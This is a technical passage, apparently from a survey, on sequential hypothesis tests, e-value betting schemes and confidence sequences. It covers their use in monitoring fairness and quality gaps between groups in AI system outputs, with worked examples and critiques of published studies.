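Johari and colleagues brought the method to online experiments in *Always Valid Inference*, and a commercial testing platform with thousands of clients adopted it. They give the possible gaps a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If d is the average difference after n pairs and V is the variance of one pair's difference, the mixture has a simple formula:

Λ̄ₙ = √(V/(V + nτ²)) × exp(n²τ²d² / (2V(V + nτ²)))

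The analyst chooses τ to match the gaps that seem plausible, and a τ that is much too large or too small delays detection. A dashboard can also show the result as an "always valid" p-value, which is 1 divided by the largest Λ̄ₙ so far, capped at 1. This p-value never rises as data arrive, and dashboard users may act on it at any time.

The formula is exact for normal data with a known variance. *A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) reports that Johari and colleagues used approximations to apply it to yes-or-no data, and that their evidence of error control for such data was empirical. Dependent observations need a further correction. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses the mixture SPRT to monitor measures such as app crashes while a new feature reaches a growing share of users. It adjusts the variance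 for correlated data by leaving out one group of observations at a time.

### Maximizing over possible gaps

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) uses the best-fitting gap instead of an average. After every observation, the monitor finds the failure rates that make the data most probable under the alternative, does the same under the null hypothesis, and divides the first probability by the second. Because the monitor estimates both rates from the data, it needs no weights or baseline. *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012) notes that both the GLR and the mixture are asymptotically optimal, meaning that their expected lengths approach the shortest possible as the permitted error rates approach zero.

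Choosing the gap after seeing the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each possible gap has a likelihood ratio with an expected value of 1 under the null hypothesis, but the largest of these ratios has an expected value above 1. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't apply to the largest ratio, and the threshold 1/α no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α.

The GLR can cause too many false alarms within the first two pairs. Suppose that only the target group's response is flawed in each of them. The best-fitting separate rates are 100% and 0%, which give the data a probability of 1. The best-fitting shared rate is 50%, which gives the data a probability of 1/16. The GLR is therefore 16, exactly Wald's upper boundary for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. If both groups have a failure rate of 23.1%, this happens 3.2% of the time, and the reverse pattern, with only the other group's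 responses flawed, is equally likely. A test for gaps in either direction would thus have a 6.3% false-alarm rate after two pairs. A minimum sample size prevents these early alarms but doesn't restore the guarantee.

With finitely many alternatives, raising the threshold keeps the GLR's false-alarm probability at or below α. *Multichannel Sequential Detection* (2016) divides α by the number of alternatives, so with ten candidate gaps the threshold rises from 20 to 200. An equally weighted mixture of the same ten likelihood ratios is always at least a tenth of the largest one, so it reaches its threshold of 20 no later than the GLR reaches 200. The mixture is therefore the better choice for a monitor who wants a firm guarantee.

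### An audit with limited access

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, June 2026) applies the GLR to audits by an outsider who can only query a model and observe its outputs. The models are small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using two standard datasets, the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS) for California and the older Adult. The groups are men and women.

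The study measured two kinds of gap. Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly identifies people with a high income in each group, so it is a quality gap. The tolerance ε was 0.05, or five percentage points, in either direction. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the boundaries were again 2.77 and −1.56. Each audit drew people at random from held-out data until the test crossed a boundary, reached its limit of 4,000 queries or ran out of people. An audit that crossed neither boundary counted as inconclusive.

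Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran 20 audits per setting at three levels of access. The auditor saw the model's yes-or-no decisions, its probability scores, or its logits (the raw numbers from which the model calculates the scores). The table gives the average number of queries and the reported verdict. The "robust" network was trained for 30 passes through the data, while the "unstable" one is smaller and was trained for a single pass.

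| Measure, data and model | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, ACS, robust | 9.2 points | 2,349, violation | 2,157, violation | 708, violation |
| Parity, ACS, unstable | 8.9 | 2,412, violation | 2,406, violation | 691, violation |
| Parity, Adult, robust | 17.2 | 191, violation | 94, violation | 77, violation |
| Parity, Adult, unstable | 17.1 | 215, violation | 114, violation | 75, violation |
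| Opportunity, ACS, robust | 2.0 | 2,711, compliant | 1,060, compliant | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Opportunity, ACS, unstable | 0.9 | 1,257, compliant | 550, compliant | 2,829, inconclusive |
| Opportunity, Adult, robust | 7.5 | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |
| Opportunity, Adult, unstable | 8.2 | 2,492, inconclusive | 3,045, inconclusive | 2,717, inconclusive |

Logits reduced the cost of the parity audits on ACS by about 70%, but they made the equal-opportunity audits there less conclusive. Audits with scores or logits are also not fully comparable to audits with decisions, because they compare the groups' average scores or logits instead. Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe them as proxies that can't establish compliance with a limit on decisions.

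The distance between the gap and the tolerance mattered more. With decisions only, a parity gap 12 points above the tolerance took about 200 queries to detect, while one 4 points above it took about 2,400. The equal-opportunity gaps on Adult were 2.5 and 3.2 points above the tolerance, and 80% and 70% of those audits, respectively, ended inconclusively. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) explains that no test can limit the probability of missing a violation for gaps arbitrarily close to the null hypothesis, so some difficulty near the tolerance is unavoidable.

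The few audits that did detect these violations are weaker evidence than they seem. Adult contains only 3,362 high-income people for this audit, so every inconclusive run examined all of them and ended with the same total, between the boundaries. The published averages imply that the runs finding a violation stopped after about 310 and 460 queries. They reached the correct verdict because of early fluctuations that the full data would have reversed.

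Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared their decision-only audits with a fixed-sample baseline that used the whole budget. On the Adult parity tests, both methods were right in every run, and the sequential audit used about 5% of the queries. On the four ACS tests, the sequential audit was right in 70% to 90% of runs and the baseline in 95% to 100%. On the Adult equal-opportunity tests, the sequential audit was right in 20% and 30% of runs and the baseline in 100%.

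This comparison favors the baseline by counting every inconclusive audit as an error. On the Adult equal-opportunity tests, the baseline also examined the same 3,362 people used to determine the correct answer, so it had little chance of being wrong. Across all 160 decision-only runs, the sequential audit gave an incorrect verdict only twice.

However, both errors were false alarms on the unstable ACS model, whose equal-opportunity gap was under one point, and they occurred in only 20 runs. A valid 5% test would produce at least two false alarms in 20 runs about a quarter of the time, and less often when the gap is this far inside the tolerance. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the test's false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. Pitsiorlas and colleagues call their boundaries operational and claim no exact error guarantee, partly because they maximize over the failure rates and partly because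 drawing people without replacement makes the observations dependent. A regulator could use such an audit to decide where to look more closely, but couldn't cite 5% as its false-alarm rate.

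## E-values: betting against equal treatment

An alarm threshold of 1/α is safe for Wald's likelihood ratio because its expected value is at most 1 when there is no gap. Any nonnegative quantity with this property is an e-value, even if it is not a likelihood ratio. A monitor can therefore also build a test by betting on which group's response will turn out to be flawed, on terms that would be fair if the system treated both groups equally. If the bets make a lot of money, the terms were probably not fair, which is evidence of a gap.

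### Wealth and e-values

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) sets out the scheme for comparing two groups. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing each pair of responses, the bettor chooses a payoff, a rule that assigns a multiplier to every possible outcome of the pair. The rule may use everything in earlier pairs but nothing in the current one. No multiplier may be negative, and their expected value must be at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The bettor then sees the pair and multiplies the wealth by the multiplier for that outcome.

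If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth after the next pair is therefore never more than the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A nonnegative supermartingale is a process that has this property and never falls below zero. The wealth is an e-value after any number of pairs, and also at whatever moment the monitor decides to stop.

For a null hypothesis that specifies a single distribution p₀, e-values and likelihood ratios are nearly the same thing. If q is the distribution under the alternative, the likelihood ratio q(x)/p₀(x) has expected value 1 under p₀, because the sum of p₀(x) × q(x)/p₀(x) over all outcomes is the sum of q(x), which is 1. Conversely, an e-value e(x) whose expected value under p₀ is exactly 1 is the likelihood ratio for the alternative q(x) = e(x)p₀(x), so anyone who bets with it is betting on that alternative, even if they never specify it.

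The hypothesis of no gap is harder because it covers every failure rate that the two groups might share, and an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 at each of those rates. A common Bayesian approach averages the likelihood over plausible shared rates and divides by that average to get a Bayes factor. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, point out that this Bayes factor has an expected value of 1 on average over those rates, but not necessarily at each one. Its false-alarm rate could therefore exceed 5% at the system's actual baseline. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, found that none of the applicable variants in an established family of Bayes factors for two proportions was a valid e-value.

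An e-value can be valid without being useful. A bettor who never stakes anything keeps a wealth of 1 forever, which satisfies the definition but detects nothing. The test's power depends on the size and direction of the bets, because the terms of the bets protect only against false alarms.

### Why an alarm at 1/α is safe at any time

If expected wealth is at most 1, the probability that wealth is 20 or more at one chosen moment is at most 1/20, because otherwise those cases alone would bring the average above 1. This is Markov's inequality. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes Ville's inequality as the extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once. Under Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth will ever reach 1/α is at most α.

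To prove the bound, suppose the bettor stops betting when wealth reaches b = 1/α or after N pairs, whichever comes first. Not betting multiplies wealth by 1, which is also a fair bet, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Final wealth is at least b in the runs that reached b and at least zero in the others. The expected final wealth is therefore at least b times the probability of reaching b within N pairs, so that probability is at most 1/b = α. This holds for every N, so it also holds for indefinite monitoring.

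Stopping when wealth first reaches 1/α produces alarms at least as often as any other stopping rule, including one that nobody wrote down. A dashboard user can therefore stop because the wealth looks high, because the budget ran out or because a manager asked for a report.

de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation that accounts for all of the bettor's expected wealth:

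1 = bP + V + D + R

P is the probability of an alarm by pair N when the null hypothesis is true. V is the expected overshoot, D is the expected loss from bets on worse than fair terms, and R is the expected wealth in runs that have not reached b. The false-alarm rate is below α whenever any of V, D or R is positive.

In the running example, suppose each bet is exactly fair and can multiply wealth by at most 1.23. Then D is zero, and if there is no quality gap, R shrinks to zero as monitoring continues. Wealth can't exceed 20 × 1.23 = 24.6 when it first crosses 20, so the false-alarm rate over unlimited monitoring is between 1/24.6, or 4.1%, and 5%, which is close to α.

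A short audit leaves more of α unused. When wealth is a likelihood ratio, R equals the probability that the test will miss the assumed gap within N pairs. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the gap within N pairs, its false-alarm rate over those pairs is at most 0.5/20, or 2.5%. De la Peña and colleagues show how to calculate a lower threshold that uses the rest of α, but the guarantee may not hold if monitoring continues past pair N. They can also use a calculation over finitely many pairs to verify a lower threshold for unlimited monitoring. For the bet with a largest multiplier of 1.23, that threshold would be at least 20/1.23, or about 16.3, so the gain would be modest.

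Wealth also converts into an always-valid p-value, as the mixture likelihood ratio did. The conversion discards some information, because the p-value can't rise when later pairs favor the null hypothesis and wealth falls.

E-values are also easier to combine than p-values. If one audit ends with a wealth of 5 and prompts a second audit on new responses, which ends with a wealth of 6, multiplying the two gives a combined wealth of 30, which exceeds the threshold of 20. Turner and colleagues note that this multiplication is valid even when the first result influences the decision to run the second test, whereas Fisher's standard method for combining p-values is not. They give the example of SWEPIS, a clinical trial that stopped early for harm. Its investigators had calculated a p-value for a sampling plan they then did not follow, so the p-value couldn't show whether the evidence justified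 stopping. An e-value would have justified stopping after the same number of events.

### The two-group bet

Chugg and colleagues adapt the scheme of Shekhar and Ramdas to fairness audits. For yes-or-no scores, let X be 1 if the target group's response is flawed and 0 if it isn't, and let Y be the same for the comparison group. After pair t, the new wealth is

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − Yₜ))

The bettor chooses λₜ, the share of wealth at stake, before seeing the pair. λₜ must lie between −1 and 1 so that wealth never becomes negative. A positive λₜ is a bet that the target group receives worse work. If both groups have the same failure rate, X − Y has an expected value of zero, so the multiplier has an expected value of 1 for any λₜ.

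With λ = 0.23, each pair multiplies wealth by 1.23 when only the target group's response is flawed and by 0.77 when only the comparison group's is. Wealth stays the same when both or neither are flawed. Eight pairs might go as follows.

| Pair | Flawed responses | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Target group's only | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 3 | Neither | 1 | 1.23 |
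| 4 | Comparison group's only | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Target group's only | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 6 | Both | 1 | 1.16 |
| 7 | Target group's only | 1.23 | 1.43 |
| 8 | Neither | 1 | 1.43 |

One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.23 × 0.77 = 0.947, so a bettor who wins and loses equally often gradually loses money. In the running example, 100 pairs would typically contain about 22 wins and 14 losses, which would raise wealth to about 2.4. If both groups had a failure rate of 23.1%, there would be about 18 of each, and wealth would fall to about 0.38.

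The best fixed λ maximizes the average growth of log wealth. If a is the probability of a win and b the probability of a loss, that λ is (a − b)/(a + b), here 0.082/0.359 = 0.229. Log wealth then grows by an average of 0.0095 per pair, compared with 0.0064 for λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, log wealth falls by an average of 0.0065 per pair even though the gap exists, because each loss halves the bettor's wealth and wins are not frequent enough to make up for it.

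With λ = 0.229, the bet's multipliers of 1.229 and 0.771 are the likelihood ratios for 61.4% against 50%, which Wald's test also uses when the monitor discards tied pairs. Betting gives the same ratios without any assumption about the baseline failure rate, and it extends to graded scores. If the judge rates vulnerability from 1 to 5 and the monitor rescales the grades to run from 0 to 1, a target response graded 4 and a comparison response graded 2 differ by 0.5, and λ = 0.23 multiplies wealth by 1.115.

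Shekhar and Ramdas extend this by letting the bettor learn from earlier pairs which feature of the data best separates the groups. A monitor could use that version to test whether responses to the two groups differ in any way, though a difference in length or tone wouldn't by itself be a quality gap.

### Learning how much to bet

The best λ depends on the failure rates, which are unknown. The monitor can estimate it from earlier pairs, because the guarantee requires only that λ be fixed before the next pair is seen. Fixing λ first avoids the problem with the generalized likelihood ratio, which fits the gap to the same pairs it then counts as evidence.

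Both Shekhar and Ramdas and Chugg and colleagues use Online Newton Step (ONS), an algorithm from machine learning that adjusts λ after every pair. Let v = X − Y. The derivative of the log multiplier ln(1 + λv) with respect to λ is v/(1 + λv), which shows how the last bet should have been different. The update moves λ in that direction, by steps that shrink as data accumulate:

zₜ = vₜ/(1 + λₜvₜ)

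Aₜ = 1 + z₁² + … + zₜ²

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (2/(2 − ln 3)) × zₜ/Aₜ

The constant is about 2.22, λ starts at zero, and the algorithm clips λ to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. A monitor interested only in gaps against the target group should use the range from 0 to 0.5. The bet then stays valid even if the target group receives better work.

The eight pairs above give a different result with that narrower range. The table omits the four ties because they change neither wealth nor λ.

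| Pair | Flawed response | λ before the pair | Wealth afterwards | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Target group's | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Comparison group's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | Target group's | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 7 | Target group's | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The bettor ends with wealth of 0.66 instead of 1.43. Because the algorithm doesn't know the gap in advance, it stakes nothing on the first informative pair, then bets too much on the next and loses half its wealth. Later adjustments are smaller. After 300 pairs in the running example, a single pair would typically move λ by only 0.01 to 0.03.

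The signs in the published ONS formulas need checking before use. Shekhar and Ramdas print the denominator as 1 − λv and subtract the step, which would be correct if wealth were multiplied by 1 − λv, but their test multiplies it by 1 + λv. *Active Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting on Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) has the denominator 1 + λv but still subtracts the step, so λ moves away from the winning side. The October 2023 version of Chugg and colleagues adds the step but subtracts the previous λ. A tied pair, for which the step is zero, would then flip λ from 0.5 to −0.5, and 64% of pairs in the running example are ties. These are probably misprints, since wealth grows as it should in Chugg and colleagues' simulations. They would make the test slow or unable to detect the gap, but they could not cause extra false alarms, because every version still fixes λ before the pair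 is observed.

A monitor can also avoid updating λ by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors, each with a different fixed λ, and tracking their total wealth. Dividing the initial wealth evenly over λ from 0 to 0.5 gives the same mixture as weighting shares from 50% to 75% equally in Wald's setting.

### When the failure rate changes for everyone

The bet can stay the same when a model update or a week of difficult requests raises the failure rate for both groups. If both groups have a failure rate of 19% at one pair and 40% at the next, the expected value of X − Y is zero at both pairs, so the expected multiplier is 1. The shared rate can even depend on earlier results, because Ville's inequality requires only that each bet be fair given the past. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below α however the shared rate changes. Chugg and colleagues prove this and show that the test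 will detect a gap that starts late and persists.

As with Wald's test, though, the two responses in a pair must come from the same period, so that an update affects both.

The two responses in a pair don't have to be independent. Shekhar and Ramdas note that their results hold if swapping the members of a pair leaves the probabilities unchanged under the null hypothesis, even when both derive from a common source. Matched test prompts meet this condition. A hard request makes both responses more likely to be flawed, but if the system treats the groups equally, neither response is more likely to be flawed than the other.

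Responses in live traffic rarely alternate between the two groups. Chugg and colleagues wait until each group has at least one new response, then bet on the difference between the groups' averages. If four comparison-group responses arrive before one from the target group, and one of the four is flawed, the comparison group's average, Y, is 0.25.

### Two-by-two e-values for yes-or-no data

Turner and colleagues start from the failure rates instead of from a bet on the difference. Their e-value covers a block of nₐ responses from one group and n_b from the other. Suppose the alternative gives the groups failure rates θₐ and θ_b. Each response contributes the probability of its result under its own group's rate, divided by the probability of the same result under a shared rate

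θ₀ = (nₐθₐ + n_bθ_b)/(nₐ + n_b)

and the e-value is the product of these ratios. With one response from each group, the shared rate in the running example is 23.1%. The e-value is then the likelihood ratio from Wald's test with its null rate at the midpoint. In a block of one target-group and four comparison-group responses, the shared rate would be 20.6%.

As in Wald's test, the true shared failure rate doesn't have to be 23.1% and may change from pair to pair. For one response from each group, suppose both groups have failure rate p. Let A be the expected ratio for the target group's response and B the expected ratio for the comparison group's. The two responses are independent, so the expected value of the e-value is AB. The two numerators add up to twice the denominator for every result, so A + B = 2. Two nonnegative numbers with a sum of 2 have a product of at most 1, so the expected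 e-value is at most 1.

For yes-or-no data, Turner and colleagues prove that no e-value for the block grows faster than theirs on average, on the log scale, when the assumed rates are the true ones. In the running example, theirs grows by 0.00950 per pair, compared with 0.00946 for the best bet on the difference. The bet on the difference grows about half of 1% more slowly because it ignores the slight evidence in tied pairs. Turner and colleagues also note that Wald's test for two proportions grows more slowly than theirs because it too discards ties.

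With matched prompts, the two-group bet can grow faster than the two-by-two e-value. Hard requests tend to produce flaws in both responses, which leaves fewer pairs with exactly one flawed response and speeds up the two-group bet's growth. The two-by-two e-value doesn't benefit, because its logarithm is the sum of one term for each group, so its average growth depends only on the two failure rates. Suppose shared difficulty reduced the pairs with exactly one flawed response from 36% to 20% of the total and left the gap at 8.2 points. The best λ for the two-group bet would rise to 0.41 and the bet's growth to about 0.017 per pair, while the two-by-two e-value would still grow by 0.0095. The simpler two-group bet therefore looks like the better choice for a monitor who sends matched prompts.

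The rates are unknown here too, so Turner and colleagues put a prior distribution on them, update it after every block and use the predicted rates for the next one. With a uniform prior, the predicted rate for each group is (flaws + 1)/(responses + 2). Both predictions start at 50%, so the first pair leaves wealth unchanged. If only the target group's response is flawed in that pair, the predictions become 67% for the target group and 33% for the other, and a second pair of the same kind multiplies wealth by 1.78. The prior affects how quickly the test detects a gap but not its false-alarm guarantee, so a monitor can base the prior on earlier audits.

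Block sizes can be chosen to match each group's share of the traffic. If 40% of responses go to one group, using two responses from that group and three from the other in each block leaves few responses unused. The sizes of later blocks can depend on the data in completed blocks. The monitor must evaluate the e-value only at the end of a block and leave out responses in any unfinished block.

### Allowing for a tolerance

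With a tolerance ε, the bet subtracts ε from the difference. Chugg and colleagues test for gaps in either direction with two bets, whose multipliers are

1 + λ(X − Y − ε) and 1 + λ(Y − X − ε)

They raise an alarm if either wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level. Each bet has at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the two together have at most a 5% chance. Someone concerned only about the target group needs only the bet on X − Y − ε and can keep the threshold of 20. To test both directions, averaging the two wealths and stopping when the average reaches 20 is never slower than waiting for either to reach 40. Shekhar and Ramdas use this kind of average for a related purpose.

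The bets are fair only if λ is not negative. The October 2023 version of Chugg and colleagues' paper allows λ from −0.5 to 0.5, but its proof doesn't account for negative values. Suppose the true gap is zero and the tolerance ε is two percentage points. X − Y − ε then averages −0.02, so a negative λ makes money on average even though the system is well within the tolerance. ONS would move λ below zero, and the monitor would eventually raise a false alarm, typically after several thousand pairs. Restricting λ to between 0 and 0.5 fixes the test.

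A tolerance slows the growth of wealth. With ε = 0.02 in the running example, a target-only flaw multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.98λ, a comparison-only flaw by 1 − 1.02λ and a tie by 1 − 0.02λ, so ties now reduce wealth slightly. The best λ falls to about 0.17, and growth per pair falls from 0.0095 to 0.0054. Two-by-two e-values can also handle a tolerance, using the more general null hypotheses of Turner and Grünwald.

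### Samples that don't match the traffic

A monitor may oversample some kinds of request. Suppose security-critical tasks are 10% of each group's traffic but half of the scored sample. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each score by its task type's share of the traffic divided by that type's share of the sample. The weights here are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for security-critical tasks and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the rest. The weighted scores have the same expected average as scores from each group's actual traffic, so the bet stays fair.

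A weight of 1.8 could make wealth negative, so the method also divides the difference by twice the largest weight, here 3.6. A flaw in an ordinary task then counts for 0.5 and a flaw in a critical task for 0.06. The more the sample departs from the traffic, the smaller the bets become and the longer the test takes. The sampling plan may change over time and differ between groups, provided the probabilities are known before each response is drawn. The weights restore each group's own mix of tasks, so they don't remove a gap that arises because one group sends harder requests.

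If the monitor knows the traffic shares only approximately but can bound the ratio of the estimated share to the true one, Chugg and colleagues divide the target group's weighted score by the upper bound and the comparison group's by the lower bound. Errors in the shares then can't create a gap, again provided λ isn't negative. But this correction also makes small gaps harder to detect. If the estimates could be wrong by 10% either way but happened to be exact, the rates of 27.2% and 19% would enter the bet as 24.7% and 21.1%, which leaves less than half of the gap. With a possible error of 20%, they would enter as 22.7% and 23.8%, and the test couldn't detect the gap.

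### Experiments on credit, census and insurance data

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on three standard datasets. The measure was again equal opportunity, calculated here from the models' average predictions.

| Data | Model | Groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | Random forest | With and without university education | 3.4 points |
| US census | Random forest | With and without a vision problem | 9 points |
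| Health insurance (synthetic) | Logistic regression | Men and women | 6.1 points |

The main text gives the census gap as about 1.1, which is impossible for predictions between 0 and 1. The appendix gives 0.09, the figure in the table. Chugg and colleagues say the examples are only illustrations, and that it isn't clear whether the census model should treat the two groups equally, since it predicts who has public health insurance.

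They compared the betting test with permutation tests on batches of k observations. One baseline tested at level α after every batch until it found a gap, which is peeking. The other tested the first batch at α/2, the next at α/4 and so on, so that the levels never summed to more than α. To measure false alarms, they made each model fair by adding the gap to the predictions for the group with the lower average. They varied α from 1% to 10% and ran each setting 300 times.

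The betting test kept its false-positive rate within the guaranteed level throughout and almost always had the shortest stopping time for a given false-positive rate. The uncorrected permutation tests were faster in a few cases, but only with false-positive rates above 50%. The corrected permutation tests were too conservative and took longer than the betting test to detect the gap.

In another experiment on the census data, the model was fair for the first 400 steps and unfair afterwards. All the tests took longer, but the betting test kept its guarantee. The corrected permutation tests sometimes had false-positive rates above 10%, the highest α in the experiment, because permutation tests assume that the data don't change over time.

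For the insurance data, Chugg and colleagues sampled people unevenly by region, taking up to 70% from the Southwest, and used the weighted bet. It was slower than betting on a uniform sample but faster than the corrected permutation tests, even though those tests used uniform data.

The baselines were weak, however. When α is 5%, halving it at every batch means the tenth test runs at a level of 0.005%, about a ninth of its level under the shares α/(k(k + 1)). Chugg and colleagues didn't compare their method with alpha spending or other sequential tests, since they wanted to persuade fairness auditors to stop using fixed-sample tests. The results support that advice, but they don't show that betting is faster than a well-designed group sequential test with a known sample size.

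Their algorithm also includes an optional last step for an audit that runs out of budget. The monitor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the final wealth is at least U/α. With α = 5% and a final wealth of 8, this gives a 40% chance of an alarm. The step preserves the guarantee if the monitor uses it once and collects no more data. It increases power, but a regulator might struggle to defend a finding against a company if the finding depended on a random draw.

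## Confidence sequences: how large the gap is at every moment

When a monitor's wealth reaches 20, there is probably a gap, but the alarm does not show whether the gap is two points or ten. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the size of the gap after every pair of responses. The monitor can check these intervals as often as they like and act on any of them.

### One guarantee for the whole series

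An ordinary 95% confidence interval carries a guarantee about one sample size, chosen in advance. If Cₙ is the interval after n pairs, the guarantee is that, for each n separately,

P(Δ is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α

A confidence sequence has to satisfy a stronger condition:

P(Δ is in Cₙ for all n) ≥ 1 − α

The key difference, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, is that the probability now covers all n together. With probability at least 95%, every interval in the series contains the true gap.

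A series of ordinary intervals falls well short of this. An ordinary interval excludes zero when the ordinary two-sided test is significant, so peeking inflates the false positive rate of both. In one simulated experiment in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021), the ordinary interval missed the true effect at several points, while the confidence sequence contained it at every observation from 30 to 10,000.

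Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the stronger condition is equivalent to 95% coverage at whatever moment the monitor stops, even if that moment is chosen in hindsight.

A monitor could also get simultaneous coverage by splitting α across looks, with, for example, α/(k(k + 1)) for look k, but the intervals would be wider. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, compared the two approaches for a measure of how strongly loan outcomes follow a model's scores. After 240 monthly looks in one simulation, the median width was 0.044 for the confidence sequence and 0.061 for the α/(k(k + 1)) split.

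### Keeping every gap that no test has rejected

A confidence sequence follows directly from the betting test. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, run a separate betting game against every possible value of an average. For a quality gap, the game against a candidate gap g multiplies wealth after each pair by

1 + λ(X − Y − g)

Each candidate gap g has its own betting game. The game for g = 0 is the bet against equal treatment, and the game for g = ε is the bet against the tolerance. The interval contains every g whose game has not reached a wealth of 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. If g is the true gap, its game is fair, so by Ville's inequality its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor tests infinitely many candidates but needs no correction for multiple testing, because only one candidate is the true gap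 and only rejecting that one would be an error.

Choosing stakes takes more care here than in a test of a single hypothesis. If every game used λ = 0.23, the best stake against zero in the running example, bets against candidates close to the true gap would lose money, because the stake is too large for such small differences from the true gap. Even after millions of pairs, the lower end of the interval would stay about four points below the observed gap. The monitor therefore has to reduce the stakes over time or spread the initial wealth over many stakes.

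### Boundaries that hold at every sample size

Howard and colleagues start from the running total of the differences and calculate a curve that its random deviations are unlikely ever to cross. Their normal mixture boundary spreads the bets over many stakes with normal weights. For scores between 0 and 1, where d is the average difference after n pairs, it gives

d ± √((n + ρ) ln((n + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / n

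The monitor must fix ρ in advance, because ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary confidence interval. At α = 0.05, ρ should be that sample size divided by 8.2. The half-width is then about 3.0/√n at that sample size and only 3.6/√n at a hundred times that size, where n is the current sample size, so Howard and colleagues advise choosing a sample size on the low side.

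They also give a "stitched" boundary, which divides time into periods that each last twice as long as the one before, gives each a share of α and joins the resulting lines into a smooth curve:

d ± 1.7 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / n)

This interval eventually shrinks faster than the normal mixture, at the best rate the law of the iterated logarithm allows. But the normal mixture is narrower over about three orders of magnitude of sample size, which covers most real monitoring.

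Both formulas give exact guarantees and require only bounded scores. The pairs don't have to be independent, and the gap may change over time, in which case the interval covers the average gap so far. The weakness of both formulas is that they allow for the largest possible variance, which is 1 for differences between −1 and 1. The variance in the running example is 0.352.

### Sequences that learn the variance

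The betting sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapts to the variance and needs no formula for the boundary. The monitor first converts each difference to a number between 0 and 1, z = (X − Y + 1)/2. For each candidate average m, half of the initial wealth goes on the true average being higher and half on its being lower. The stake at pair t is

λₜ = √(2 ln(2/α) / (σ̂² t ln(t + 1)))

where σ̂² is the variance estimated from earlier pairs, with a cap that keeps wealth positive. The stake grows when the scores vary little and shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee again requires only bounded scores, with an average that stays the same given the past.

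An empirical-Bernstein sequence also estimates the variance but has an explicit formula. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive one version, and Howard and colleagues give another for α = 0.05. If V is the sum of squared differences between each z and the average of the earlier ones, and V is at least 1, the half-width for the average of z is

(1.7 √(V(ln ln(2V) + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln(2V) + 13) / n

Doubling it gives the half-width for the gap. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) shows that empirical-Bernstein intervals and those based on Hoeffding's older inequality for bounded data are both special cases of betting, so choosing between them means choosing how much to bet.

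The extra 13 in the formula makes the interval wide at first, but using the actual variance makes it narrower when failures are rare. If both groups had a failure rate of 1%, this formula would give ±0.9 percentage points after 10,000 pairs, while the normal mixture with ρ = 30 would give ±3.4.

### Asymptotic sequences

Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead multiply the normal mixture's half-width by the estimated standard deviation of one pair's difference, s. In an equivalent form, their interval is

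d ± s √((n + ρ) ln((n + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / n

A monitor would get the same interval by keeping every gap that the mixture SPRT of Johari and colleagues had not rejected, with s² as the variance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues justify using an estimated variance by proving that the ratio between this half-width and that of some exact confidence sequence approaches 1 as data accumulate. The proof assumes independent observations from one distribution and a condition slightly stronger than finite variance, so the scores need not be bounded. The method also extends to estimates that adjust for differences between groups in observational data, where no exact interval exists even at a fixed sample size. This could matter for live traffic, where the groups bring different tasks.

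The drawback is that nobody can say how many pairs are enough for the interval to be reliable. After one pair, s is zero and the interval has no width, so a monitor has to wait before using it. The wait is longer when flaws are rare. Suppose 4% of the target group's responses and 1% of the comparison group's are flawed. There is an 8% chance that none of the first 50 pairs would differ, and the interval would then contain only zero, although the true gap is three percentage points. Betting against a three-point gap could at most have doubled the starting money over those pairs, so the betting sequence would still include that gap. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, a similar interval with an estimated variance missed the true average too often when the data were yes-or-no with a 1% rate.

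### The running example at two sample sizes

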